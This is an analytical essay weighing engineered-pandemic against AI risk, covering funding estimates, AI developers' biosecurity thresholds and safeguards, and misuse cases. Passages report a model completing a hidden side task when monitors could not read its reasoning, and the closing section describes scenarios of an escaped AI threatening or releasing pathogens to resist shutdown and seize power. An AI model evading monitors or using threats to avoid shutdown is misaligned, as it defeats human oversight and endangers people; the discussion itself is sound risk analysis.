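In its pandemic guide, 80,000 Hours guesses that catastrophic pandemics are "somewhat less pressing" than threats from advanced AI, but probably not massively so. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, though it concedes that the AI risk is more speculative, since experience has shown that pandemics can kill on a large scale.

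80,000 Hours judges pandemics more tractable than AI safety. Public health is an established field with well-developed science, and specialists can name several measures that would very probably reduce the risk, whereas AI safety researchers still disagree about the basic approach. But biosecurity's long history, which helps make pandemics more tractable, also makes them less neglected, and they remained so even after interest in AI safety began to grow quickly in 2023. 80,000 Hours doesn't quantify the effect of this history on either tractability or neglectedness.

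In its career guide, 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI as the top problem, followed by the use of AI to concentrate power and then engineered pandemics, but describes the three as "nearly tied". AI takes two of the three places partly because 80,000 Hours lists these AI risks as separate problems. The guide also discusses AI-assisted biological weapons under the risks from AI.

80,000 Hours doesn't expect everyone to work on the problem it ranks first. A biologist who finds pandemics more motivating may do more good working on them, even if AI is the bigger and more neglected problem.

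### How likely a catastrophe is

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. These are one philosopher's judgements, and nobody can calculate them from a record of past extinctions.

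80,000 Hours prefers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject specialists and experienced forecasters estimated the chances of extreme events. It reports ranges that run between the median answers of the different groups, and the three ranges for biology describe quite different events:

| Event by 2100 | Range of group medians |
|---|---|
| A genetically engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 4–10% |
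| A biological catastrophe kills at least 10% of people | about 1–3% |
| A biological catastrophe causes human extinction | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100 |

The first two ranges are fairly narrow, but the last spans a factor of 500. Forecasters tended to give lower numbers than specialists. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody has shown they can forecast accurately over decades. It also warns that the organisers chose specialists who already worked on catastrophic risk and may be more worried than their colleagues.

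Other estimates are no closer together. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk and got 2 per cent for extinction by 2100. In a 2020 review of Ord's book, James Fodor estimated 0.0002 per cent by 2120, less than one 15,000th of Ord's figure. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 figure for biological war and terrorism works out at about 0.02 per cent over a century, if the risk stays constant.

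Even for less extreme events, estimates depend heavily on how forecasters are asked. According to 80,000 Hours, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a nearly 14 per cent chance that a natural or engineered pandemic would cut the world's population by 10 per cent by 2100. The tournament's range for much the same event was 1 to 3 per cent.

### What each field already receives

Spending totals depend heavily on what people include, though spending looks easier to measure than risk. The world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and containing disease outbreaks, according to a 2024 estimate that 80,000 Hours uses. Governments provide nearly all of it, and philanthropists about $1 billion. 80,000 Hours puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from about $17 billion in 2019.

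Most of this money would do little against a new engineered pathogen. Some of it pays for vaccines against known diseases, and some for defences against anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. 80,000 Hours therefore estimates that total spending aimed at worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. It bases this on the work of Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, who weighted existing programmes by relevance and estimated $1 billion to $10 billion. In an older profile of the problem, Lewis had settled on roughly $1 billion. Likely less than $100 million goes to the measures that look most effective in the worst cases.

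80,000 Hours puts annual spending on AI alignment and control, which is close to AI safety in the narrow sense, at $1 billion. This is a deliberately high, order-of-magnitude estimate of government and grant money, so it seems to leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A 2025 analysis found about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers and 500 non-technical ones. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks of all kinds.

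These figures can differ without any of them being wrong, but setting $130 billion for pandemics against $1 billion for AI compares all of outbreak control with one specialised part of AI safety. The $10 billion figure is a better match, though it still includes programmes in which engineered pandemics are a small part of the work.

### A worked example

Ord estimates that the risk from AI is three times the risk from engineered pandemics. If the two problems are equally tractable and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing funding, that dollar does more good in biosecurity only if AI safety already receives more than three times as much money as biosecurity.

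On 80,000 Hours' upper figures, AI safety receives a tenth as much money as work on catastrophic pandemics, so an extra dollar would do 30 times as much good in AI safety. With Lewis's figure of $1 billion for biosecurity, it would do only three times as much good there. If we count only the $100 million that goes to the most promising biosecurity measures, an extra dollar would do more than three times as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. All three comparisons use the same estimates of risk and differ only in what they count as biosecurity spending. The last is unfair to AI safety, because the $1 billion counted for AI safety surely includes some less promising work too, but nobody has published a figure for the most promising AI safety work alone.

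It is equally uncertain how much of the risk should be counted under AI rather than engineered pandemics. Some of Ord's 1 in 30 presumably involves attackers who would fail without AI. There is no good estimate of how much, so this section simply assumes 60 per cent. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, gives some reason to think the share could be large. It attributes only about 5 per cent of the risk to accidents by well-intentioned scientists and most of it to terrorists and other attackers outside governments, who have so far lacked the technology and might get it through AI. But its author says the breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics", and gives no figure for AI's share.

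That 60 per cent could instead be counted as AI risk, on the grounds that the attacks would not happen without AI. This assumes that Ord's figure for unaligned AI did not already include them.

| | Engineered pandemics | AI | Biosecurity wins if AI safety already gets more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 3.3% | 10% | 3 times as much |
| After moving 60% | 1.3% | 12% | 9 times as much |

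Relabeling two percentage points of risk has made the case for biosecurity look three times weaker, although no attacker has become more or less dangerous.

A stockpile of respirators would reduce risk by the same amount whether AI-assisted pandemics are counted under pandemics or under AI. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, modelled a supply for essential workers worldwide and estimated that it would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. If such a stockpile cut the risk of an existential engineered pandemic by a tenth for as long as it was maintained, the reduction would be a third of a percentage point per century on Ord's figures. A funder who counted AI-assisted pandemics under AI, and credited the stockpile only with reducing the remaining pandemic risk, would miss 60 per cent of its value, because respirators also protect people from pathogens made with a chatbot's help.

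The share of the risk that depends on AI does matter for some other measures. A safeguard in AI models that stopped half of all AI-dependent attacks would remove one percentage point of risk if those attacks make up 60 per cent of Ord's estimate, but only about a sixth of a point if they make up 10 per cent. A funder choosing between safeguards and respirators therefore needs to know how much of the risk depends on AI, but not which cause the risk is counted under.

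Anthrax spending shows that the average value of work in a cause can be misleading. In an online discussion of Ord's estimates, Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and advised a European government for 13 years, complained that the United States had spent some $40 billion to $50 billion on anthrax research since 2001, for a disease with very few American cases. He saw this as a reason to doubt biosecurity as a cause. Jeff Kaufman answered that biosecurity "isn't a knob that we turn between 'less' and 'more'". He agreed that the anthrax research had probably made people less safe, and suspected the same of the median biosecurity project. If he is right, the formula's assumption that every extra dollar helps a little is wrong for much of the field, but some projects could still be excellent.

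Todd has estimated that the best measurable projects in a field are usually 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average one, and that the gap would grow by another factor of 2 to 10 if people could include projects whose effects they can't measure in advance. The combined spread is 6 to 100 times. He didn't look at biosecurity, but if the same holds there, the differences between projects within a field are about as large as the 30-fold difference between the fields. A funder should therefore compare the next respirator grant directly with the next AI safety grant. Separate entries help funders find areas that few people have looked at, but they are a poor guide to choosing between two particular projects.

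### 80,000 Hours turns towards AI

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours acted on its own ranking and announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and wanted to influence its development before laws and norms became fixed. In early 2026 it changed the wording to "within the next decade" and said it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030.

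80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on pandemics online, though perhaps less prominently. It would do "little to no investigation" into careers outside AI and set a much higher bar for new material on other subjects. It would still advise people on how AI affects biosecurity. For anything else, staff would ask how much the work helps AI go better, which is a looser test than whether the work is about AI. They weren't sure, for example, whether updates on mirror bacteria would pass. 80,000 Hours has still kept its main pandemic guide current, with spending figures for 2026.

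The announcement also includes some of the reasoning about individual projects that the worked example requires. Listing a biosecurity job on the organisation's job board takes hardly any effort away from finding AI jobs, so those listings would continue, with a higher bar. Writing an article about biosecurity careers takes time that could go to AI, so the decision about articles was different, even though both concern the same cause.

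80,000 Hours conceded that its focus on AI would leave other fields more neglected, and suggested that somebody might start an organisation for biosecurity careers. Commenting on the forum version of the announcement, a reader called Rocky objected that a small new group could not easily replace 13 years of accumulated trust, search rankings and advice. Rocky wanted the AI work to go into a sister organisation, so the original could keep serving people who were not persuaded about AI. Rocky also thought the decision might be a mistake even for someone who expected AGI soon, because if powerful AI is five years away, the world needs biosecurity specialists to be doing their best work now, whether or not they think of it as AI work.

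A member of the 80,000 Hours team replied that the team had considered a separate website and might still build one. The team had to decide how to use its existing staff and audience, and its site didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. The team member agreed that biological risks remained very important and said that biosecurity work fit the new strategy if it had a key role in a world of rapidly advancing AI.

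Rocky's objection is stronger for biosecurity than for many other causes. 80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics nearly level with the two AI problems, so a modest loss of career advice for biosecurity might reverse the order. The ranking also depends on what everyone else is doing. If many advisers and funders move to AI at once, the group may move too far even if each is right about its own next dollar. Publishing the strategy was sensible because it gave others the chance to fill the gap.

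### Whether the biological estimates are too high

The worked example depends entirely on Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. In part 13 of *Exaggerating the risks*, Thorstad argues that Ord never justified that number. He says Ord describes dangers that most specialists already accept, then assigns permanent ruin a far higher probability than those dangers support.

Thorstad disputes each piece of Ord's evidence that engineered pandemics are an existential risk. Dangerous pathogens do escape from laboratories, but this is evidence of a risk of pandemics like the one in 1918, which nobody thinks would end civilisation. A thousand-page report commissioned by the US government on the risks of gain-of-function research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not discuss existential risk. The Soviet bioweapons programme was enormous, but Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that it never produced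 a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a doomsday pathogen as a deterrent, but Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which, unlike a pathogen, they can aim at a chosen target.

Ord's main example of a group that might exploit wider access to biotechnology is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that killed people with nerve gas in the 1990s and tried to make an anthrax weapon. Thorstad disputes that the sect wanted to destroy humanity. Even if it did, he says, Ord needed to show that such a group could soon cause an existential catastrophe, not only that it had a motive. Extinction in particular would be very hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments where people live.

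The best reply came from Steven Byrnes, a reader who pointed out that the forecast runs to 2100. Amateur biology in 2023, or a weapons programme that used the science of 1985, provides little evidence about what people will be able to do in 2085, and nobody can have direct evidence of that yet.

This is a good answer to the historical part of Thorstad's case, but it doesn't justify Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect isn't obvious. He thought the risk would probably rise, but he still found Ord's estimate opaque.

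Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical is less well supported. One reader traced it to two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four people. Another pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Thorstad had mentioned that the superforecasters, who have an excellent record on shorter-range questions, cut their median estimate of the biological risk tenfold during the tournament, but not that the specialists in the subject raised theirs from 0.7 to 1 per cent. That is lower than Ord's figure, but it hardly suggests deep scepticism. However, about 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts may not represent their professions.

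Thorstad makes a good case that 1 in 30 lacks support, but he doesn't establish a better number, and the ranking depends heavily on which number is used. If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is right but the biological risk is 1 per cent, biosecurity ranks higher only when AI safety already gets more than ten times as much money. At the 0.02 per cent implied by Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate, AI safety would have to get more than 500 times as much. But it would be inconsistent to apply this scepticism only to biology. Ord's AI estimate is also a judgement about technology that doesn't exist yet, and Thorstad criticises a prominent argument for existential risk from AI earlier in the same series. If both estimates are ten times too high, the ranking doesn't change.

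Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people overstate the value of preventing existential catastrophes, partly because they ignore background risk. Preventing one catastrophe secures less of the future if others are likely to follow. This applies to AI and pandemics alike, so it is mainly a reason to compare both with other causes, such as global health.

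A lower estimate of the risk weakens the case for the respirators less than it first appears to. We can still assume that the stockpile cuts the risk by a tenth, while counting an existential catastrophe as the death of all eight billion people alive today and ignoring future generations. A century of stockpiling would cost about $250 billion. On Ord's estimate, it would save 27 million lives in expectation, at roughly $9,000 each. With a risk of 0.02 per cent, it would save 160,000, at about $1.6 million each. That is not far from the amount many US government agencies are willing to spend to save a life, which 80,000 Hours puts at over $1 million. These figures also leave out the lives the respirators would save in pandemics that stop short of extinction.

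## The case for treating biological misuse as AI safety

A funder can rank engineered pandemics and AI as separate causes without deciding who should stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen. AI developers and governments have mostly given that job to the people who handle other severe AI risks, mainly because a developer has far more control over its model than anyone else does.

The argument begins with the claim that a company offering a model to millions of people is responsible for misuse it could have prevented, because it can foresee that a few of them will want to do harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts something like this. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services, and that the risks will grow unless "AI developers and society's defenders"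 act.

Being able to foresee misuse isn't enough to make a company responsible for preventing it. The publisher of a microbiology textbook can also foresee that a bad person might read it, and hardly anyone thinks publishers should vet their readers. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can check each question, decline to answer it and close the account, while a publisher can't watch what readers do with a chapter or take it back.

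That control is greatest before release, when outsiders can test the model only if the developer lets them. The developer can also test the model without its usual safeguards, as Anthropic (2026) did for the recent evaluations in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models and tests. Such testing matters because a refusal shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. If the developer publishes an open-weight model, it loses most of its control at release.

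Developers take more care over biology than over, say, cheating at homework because the harm could be so much more severe. Anthropic calls biological misuse "one of the most serious risks of frontier AI models", meaning the most capable ones, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, so a developer that waits for proof of harm may act too late.

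All this gives developers a duty to act, but it doesn't settle what to call the work. An AI company could hire biologists and call their work biosecurity, just as a chemical manufacturer meets its duties by hiring toxicologists. In practice, the large developers built one procedure for severe risks from a model, and it covers both biological misuse and the risk that the model itself misbehaves.

### How a developer's framework handles biology

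Anthropic's version of this procedure is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Its example was a capability in biological science that could help create dangerous weapons. By May 2026 Anthropic (2026) had issued eight versions of the policy, but the basic steps are still recognisable.

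The company first defines two thresholds for dangerous capabilities involving chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Roughly, a CB-1 model would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack, and a CB-2 model would increase the damage the most capable attackers could do.

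Anthropic then runs automated tests on the model. For its leading models, it also uses red teaming, in which experts try to get the model to do dangerous work. It used only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because it was not among the most capable models.

Next the company has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. The evidence is often unclear, so the rule for doubtful cases matters. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, gives an early example. The tests couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, so Anthropic released it under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having shown that they were necessary.

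In September 2026, Anthropic similarly treated Claude Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because it found the model broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical training. This decision does not show that Opus 5.5 can turn a beginner into a weapon-maker. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident that any model had passed the lower threshold.

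For CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 could not replace scarce human experts. The experts who tested the model found that it had trouble producing new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on papers' abstracts, and it made errors that users who didn't know the subject failed to notice.

The last step is to apply safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers of them. Access controls would set how much each customer could do. Automatic filters, called classifiers, would scan the user's request and the model's answer as the model wrote it. Slower monitoring would examine conversations in more depth, using a model that needs less compute to pick out suspicious ones for a better model to study. Finally, staff would look for new tricks that got past the other layers and retrain the filters to catch them.

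Anthropic used access controls when it released one underlying model in two forms, as its *System Card* (2026) explains. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is for approved customers, including some who work in the life sciences. Anthropic can therefore answer a vaccine researcher's question about a virus while refusing one from an unapproved user.

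The safeguards don't follow the thresholds exactly. Opus 5.5 is officially below CB-2, yet Anthropic restricts its use for dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is also officially below CB-2, but it is much less capable than Opus 5.5 in this area and has narrower safeguards. This approach seems sensible, since danger presumably increases gradually, and a company that did nothing until a model crossed a threshold would be relying too much on its own measurements.

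### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

The most obvious weakness in this system is that the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and judges the result. It can also change the rules, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it revised its threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic described the change as a clarification. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the older wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. To meet the new threshold, a model would have to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

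About two weeks later, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 and judged that it did not cross CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds uncomfortably close to the older wording. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have failed the old test, because CB-2 also depends on whether the weapon is new. But outsiders have some reason to wonder whether it would have, and they can't run the assessment themselves.

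In an outside review of the public evidence behind the same decision for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Human experts may well be the right judges of whether a model has original ideas, which is hard to score automatically, but they are slow and expensive, and two groups of experts might disagree.

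OpenAI uses a similar system called the Preparedness Framework. In June 2025 it warned that it expected future models to reach a higher level of biological risk. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4 two months before.

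| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help for a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon | High: meaningful help for a similar person to create a known threat |
| Higher threshold | CB-2: help with new weapons that would otherwise need rare expertise | Critical: help for an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or an AI system that completes the work without a person |
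| First model treated as reaching the lower threshold | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (under an earlier name for the threshold) | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |

The two companies set similar thresholds, and each first applied the lower one because it was unsure whether its model had reached it. OpenAI's higher threshold also covers a model that could make a pathogen with laboratory equipment and no human help. Such a model would be dangerous if a terrorist used it or if it escaped control, so one test of that ability would serve AI safety in both the broad and the narrow sense.

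### The same choice in public bodies

Governments and international bodies have made much the same choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to analyse each risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. The code therefore lists biological misuse and loss of control as different risks but applies the same procedure to both.

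The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, also covers both risks, listing biological and chemical weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and it also funds alignment research. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it listed these weapons among the security risks the institute would concentrate on, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

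The American AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and kept its work on biology through at least the first change. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The government wanted less regulation and more attention to foreign competitors, but it still asked CAISI to help companies develop voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemicals. The centre's name now includes "Super Intelligence", after President Trump told federal agencies to use that term for AI.

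Public institutes also take part in the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers biological red teaming with CAISI and separate testing by the British institute, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes biological work with CAISI. This involvement slightly weakens the complaint that companies evaluate their own models, although the company still makes the final decision.

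In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord calls for the companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and names biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas that need safeguards. The accord also calls for outside assessments and a board committee to read them. Trump then set up a task force with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists biosecurity as part of the task force's work.

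This is good evidence of how institutions use the words, but weaker evidence that they have divided the work well, because a government with one AI institute will send it every question about AI, however unrelated. In the American case, officials dropped the word "safety" but kept asking whether models could help someone make a weapon. This suggests that the label matters less than people on either side of the dispute over "AI safety" tend to assume.

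### What Anthropic found its users doing

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, gives an unusually concrete example of the misuse a developer can see. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Five of the cases involved work that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

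The users were working scientists. In one case, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed gain-of-function research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, more harmful.

Some press coverage made this sound like a series of foiled attacks. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* refers to "several potential plots". Anthropic was more careful, saying it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. It said the cases gave evidence of what its models could do but could not show that anyone would use this ability to make a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody had announced a plan to kill everybody, and that the situation was "incredibly nuanced". The company banned the accounts anyway, because wrongly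 leaving them open could have led to great harm.

The grant application supports the developers' argument about control. Nobody had ordered DNA for the proposed project through Claude, and there was no outbreak to detect. DNA sellers and wastewater laboratories would have had nothing to examine at that stage, but Anthropic could see the plan while it was still a draft. Anthropic says it used what it learned from its investigations to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

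But the decision required knowledge of biology and the rules for biological research. Even specialists disagree about which experiments are worth the danger, as the long dispute over gain-of-function research shows. A funding agency or a university safety committee would normally judge such a proposal, knowing the scientist's record and the laboratory's facilities. Anthropic had to judge from the user's activity on its service. It may have been right to stop helping, but banning the user doesn't stop the project, and it could punish a scientist whose work the authorities would allow.

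The cases also don't fit the lower threshold well, because CB-1 is about people with only basic training and the people Anthropic caught were professionals. Five cases are too few to show who is most likely to misuse a model, particularly since Anthropic published the ones it considered most notable. But they do suggest that a developer who planned only for amateurs would fail to anticipate some of the harder decisions.

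### The letter from the heads of the AI companies

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for laws requiring DNA synthesis screening and recordkeeping, which suggests that they don't think AI developers can prevent biological misuse by themselves. Nobel laureates, biologists and national security specialists also signed it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Open Letter* (2026), in the biotechnology trade publication GEN, dates it to the evening of 3 June.

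The letter calls on American legislators to require synthesis screening, in which manufacturers of DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are. It also calls for screening of the equipment that makes these materials, and for records that investigators could use to trace an order. Many manufacturers already screen voluntarily. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Google alertam EUA sobre risco de armas biológicas* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order called for revising the US federal screening framework, and that regulators had not finished a replacement. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill that would make screening mandatory.

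The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the signatories' reason for acting now, which was "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers around biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Congress a similar warning in 2023. He said that a straightforward extrapolation to the systems of two or three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI could supply the missing pieces for large attacks. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards within that period, although, as with Opus 4, it did so because it couldn't rule out the danger.

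The letter's main demands fall on companies that sell DNA and related equipment, so there is some truth in the criticism that AI companies were asking Congress to regulate somebody else. But Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that DNA manufacturers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too. So did Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, who called mandatory screening a practical and effective way to reduce growing risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) lists Sayash Kapoor, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, as another signatory. People can evidently support the measure while disagreeing about how dangerous the models are.

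### Who does what under this view

The frameworks and the letter together imply a division of labour. AI developers test their models, restrict dangerous answers, watch for misuse and protect the models' parameters from theft. DNA manufacturers screen orders. Everyone else in pandemic preparedness continues to detect outbreaks, stockpile respirators and develop vaccines. On this division, AI safety includes AI-enabled biological misuse but not engineered pandemics as a whole.

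In Stephanie Batalis's terms, AI developers mostly deal with the planning of an attack, and biosecurity deals with the physical work and the consequences. This boundary is workable, partly because it matches what each group can control. Anthropic can change Claude in an afternoon but has no authority over a hospital's stock of masks, and the reverse is true of a health ministry.

Some jobs still need both kinds of specialist. The tests for Claude Opus 4 included one on whether the model could help someone evade DNA screening, so the testers had to understand a biosecurity defence. The access scheme for Mythos 5.1 has a similar requirement, because somebody has to judge whether a biologist who asks for fewer restrictions is trustworthy and has a good reason for asking.

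The arrangement also has gaps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks apply only to their own models, and a university group that releases a biological AI model may have no safety team. Even among the large organisations, it is unclear who should estimate the total remaining risk. Anthropic says that with its safeguards the catastrophic risk from CB-1 weapons is "low but not negligible". The actual risk depends on things outside the company's control, including whether an attacker can find a DNA supplier that doesn't screen. If screening is patchy, a model needs stronger safeguards to reach the same level of safety, and somebody who knows both fields has to work out how much stronger.

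### Whether misuse work displaces alignment research

People who worry mainly about loss of control have reason to be uneasy about giving developers this job. A company has a limited number of safety researchers and limited time before a release, and work on biology uses some of both. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to align a model with its developer's aims. Biological weapons are also much easier to explain to a minister than a model that conceals what it is doing. A company could have excellent biology filters and a reputation for safety while knowing little more than before about how to control a system more capable than its own staff.

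Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the two kinds of work have a good deal in common. Anthropic used the same process to assess Opus 5.5 for biological weapons risk, for its ability to automate AI research, and for the risk that it would act against the company's intentions. Some of the tools are similar too. A biology filter is a model that checks another model's output for danger, and Anthropic uses automated monitors in much the same way to catch a model secretly pursuing a harmful side task. Good security around a model's parameters keeps out thieves and would also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

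Tests for misuse can also reveal problems of control. In July 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5, meaning the risk that it would behave in ways the company didn't intend, as very low. The following month the company raised its general estimate of this risk to low, because models had behaved unexpectedly during cybersecurity testing. Such tests measure abilities that an attacker could use, but they also gave the company evidence about what its models would do on their own initiative. Biology has no equally clear example yet, but one could easily arise as developers start to test agents that can run laboratory equipment.

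The overlap has limits. Monitors that could read Opus 5.5's reasoning almost always caught it carrying out a hidden task, but when they couldn't read it, the model succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test. Filtering biology is easier in this respect, because a user who wants instructions must eventually receive something a person can understand, whereas a model with its own aims doesn't have to explain them to anyone. Better biology filters would probably do little to detect hidden aims, which is the problem alignment researchers care about most.

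How much alignment work a company loses by working on biological misuse also depends on who does that work. A virologist who spends a month trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude would probably not have spent it on the theory of deceptive AI, so the loss is small. The loss is larger for an engineer who could build either a biology filter or a monitor for hidden aims. But if the company dropped its biology work, it might move that engineer to alignment or just release the model sooner.

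## The case that pandemic defence reduces the risk from AI itself

Some biosecurity specialists think their work also protects people if we lose control of AI. If respirators, clean indoor air and early detection made pathogens a poor weapon, an AI system that tried to attack humanity would have one fewer way to do it, even if nobody had worked out how to give it the right goals.

80,000 Hours briefly argues in its pandemic guide that pandemic defence also reduces the risk from AI. An AI system could design and release a pathogen with fewer resources than it would need to launch a nuclear missile. It could use the pathogen as a threat when negotiating with humanity, or as a weapon to weaken civilisation and seize power.

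Nuclear missiles are a low bar for comparison, since governments guard them more closely than almost anything else. An AI system without a body would still have to get people to do the laboratory work, by paying, persuading or tricking them, or take over machines that could do it. It would also need materials, so DNA screening would hinder it much as it would hinder a terrorist. The argument therefore supports preventive measures like screening as well as protective ones like masks.

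### Why an escaped system might use a pathogen

A government has a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, because it would probably infect its own people, but software can't fall ill. In a 2025 interview with Andrew Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that an AI system could gain a strong bargaining position against people who wanted to shut it down just by threatening to use such a weapon. Snyder-Beattie answered that pandemic defences could help through "deterrence by denial", discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to work. The usual alternative, a threat to retaliate, would be hard to carry out against a program with copies on many servers.

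An AI system would not be entirely safe from a pandemic, though. Its computers need electricity, repairs and spare parts, and for now people supply all of these. If the system killed most of humanity with nothing to take over their work, it would probably stop running soon afterwards.

Snyder-Beattie takes this into account in his scenario. He imagines a system that has escaped from a laboratory but is not vastly more intelligent than people. Other companies will soon have more powerful systems, so it has little time to act. It might find a way to survive without most of humanity, then release many biological weapons to stop the other companies. Even a small chance of success might make this worth trying. He also thinks there could be many AI systems at once, some with strange goals, and Wiblin added that a system might attack just because it was erratic.

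*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that 80,000 Hours cites to illustrate the idea, describes a much more powerful system. Its writers include a former OpenAI researcher and a highly ranked forecaster. In one of its two endings, companies and governments keep racing, and AI systems with their own goals spend years winning people's trust. By the end of 2028, factories under AI management produce a million robots a month. A year later, hardly anyone could resist, because AI has captured the political institutions too. The AI attacks only in mid-2030, when the remaining people are in the way of new factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the survivors.

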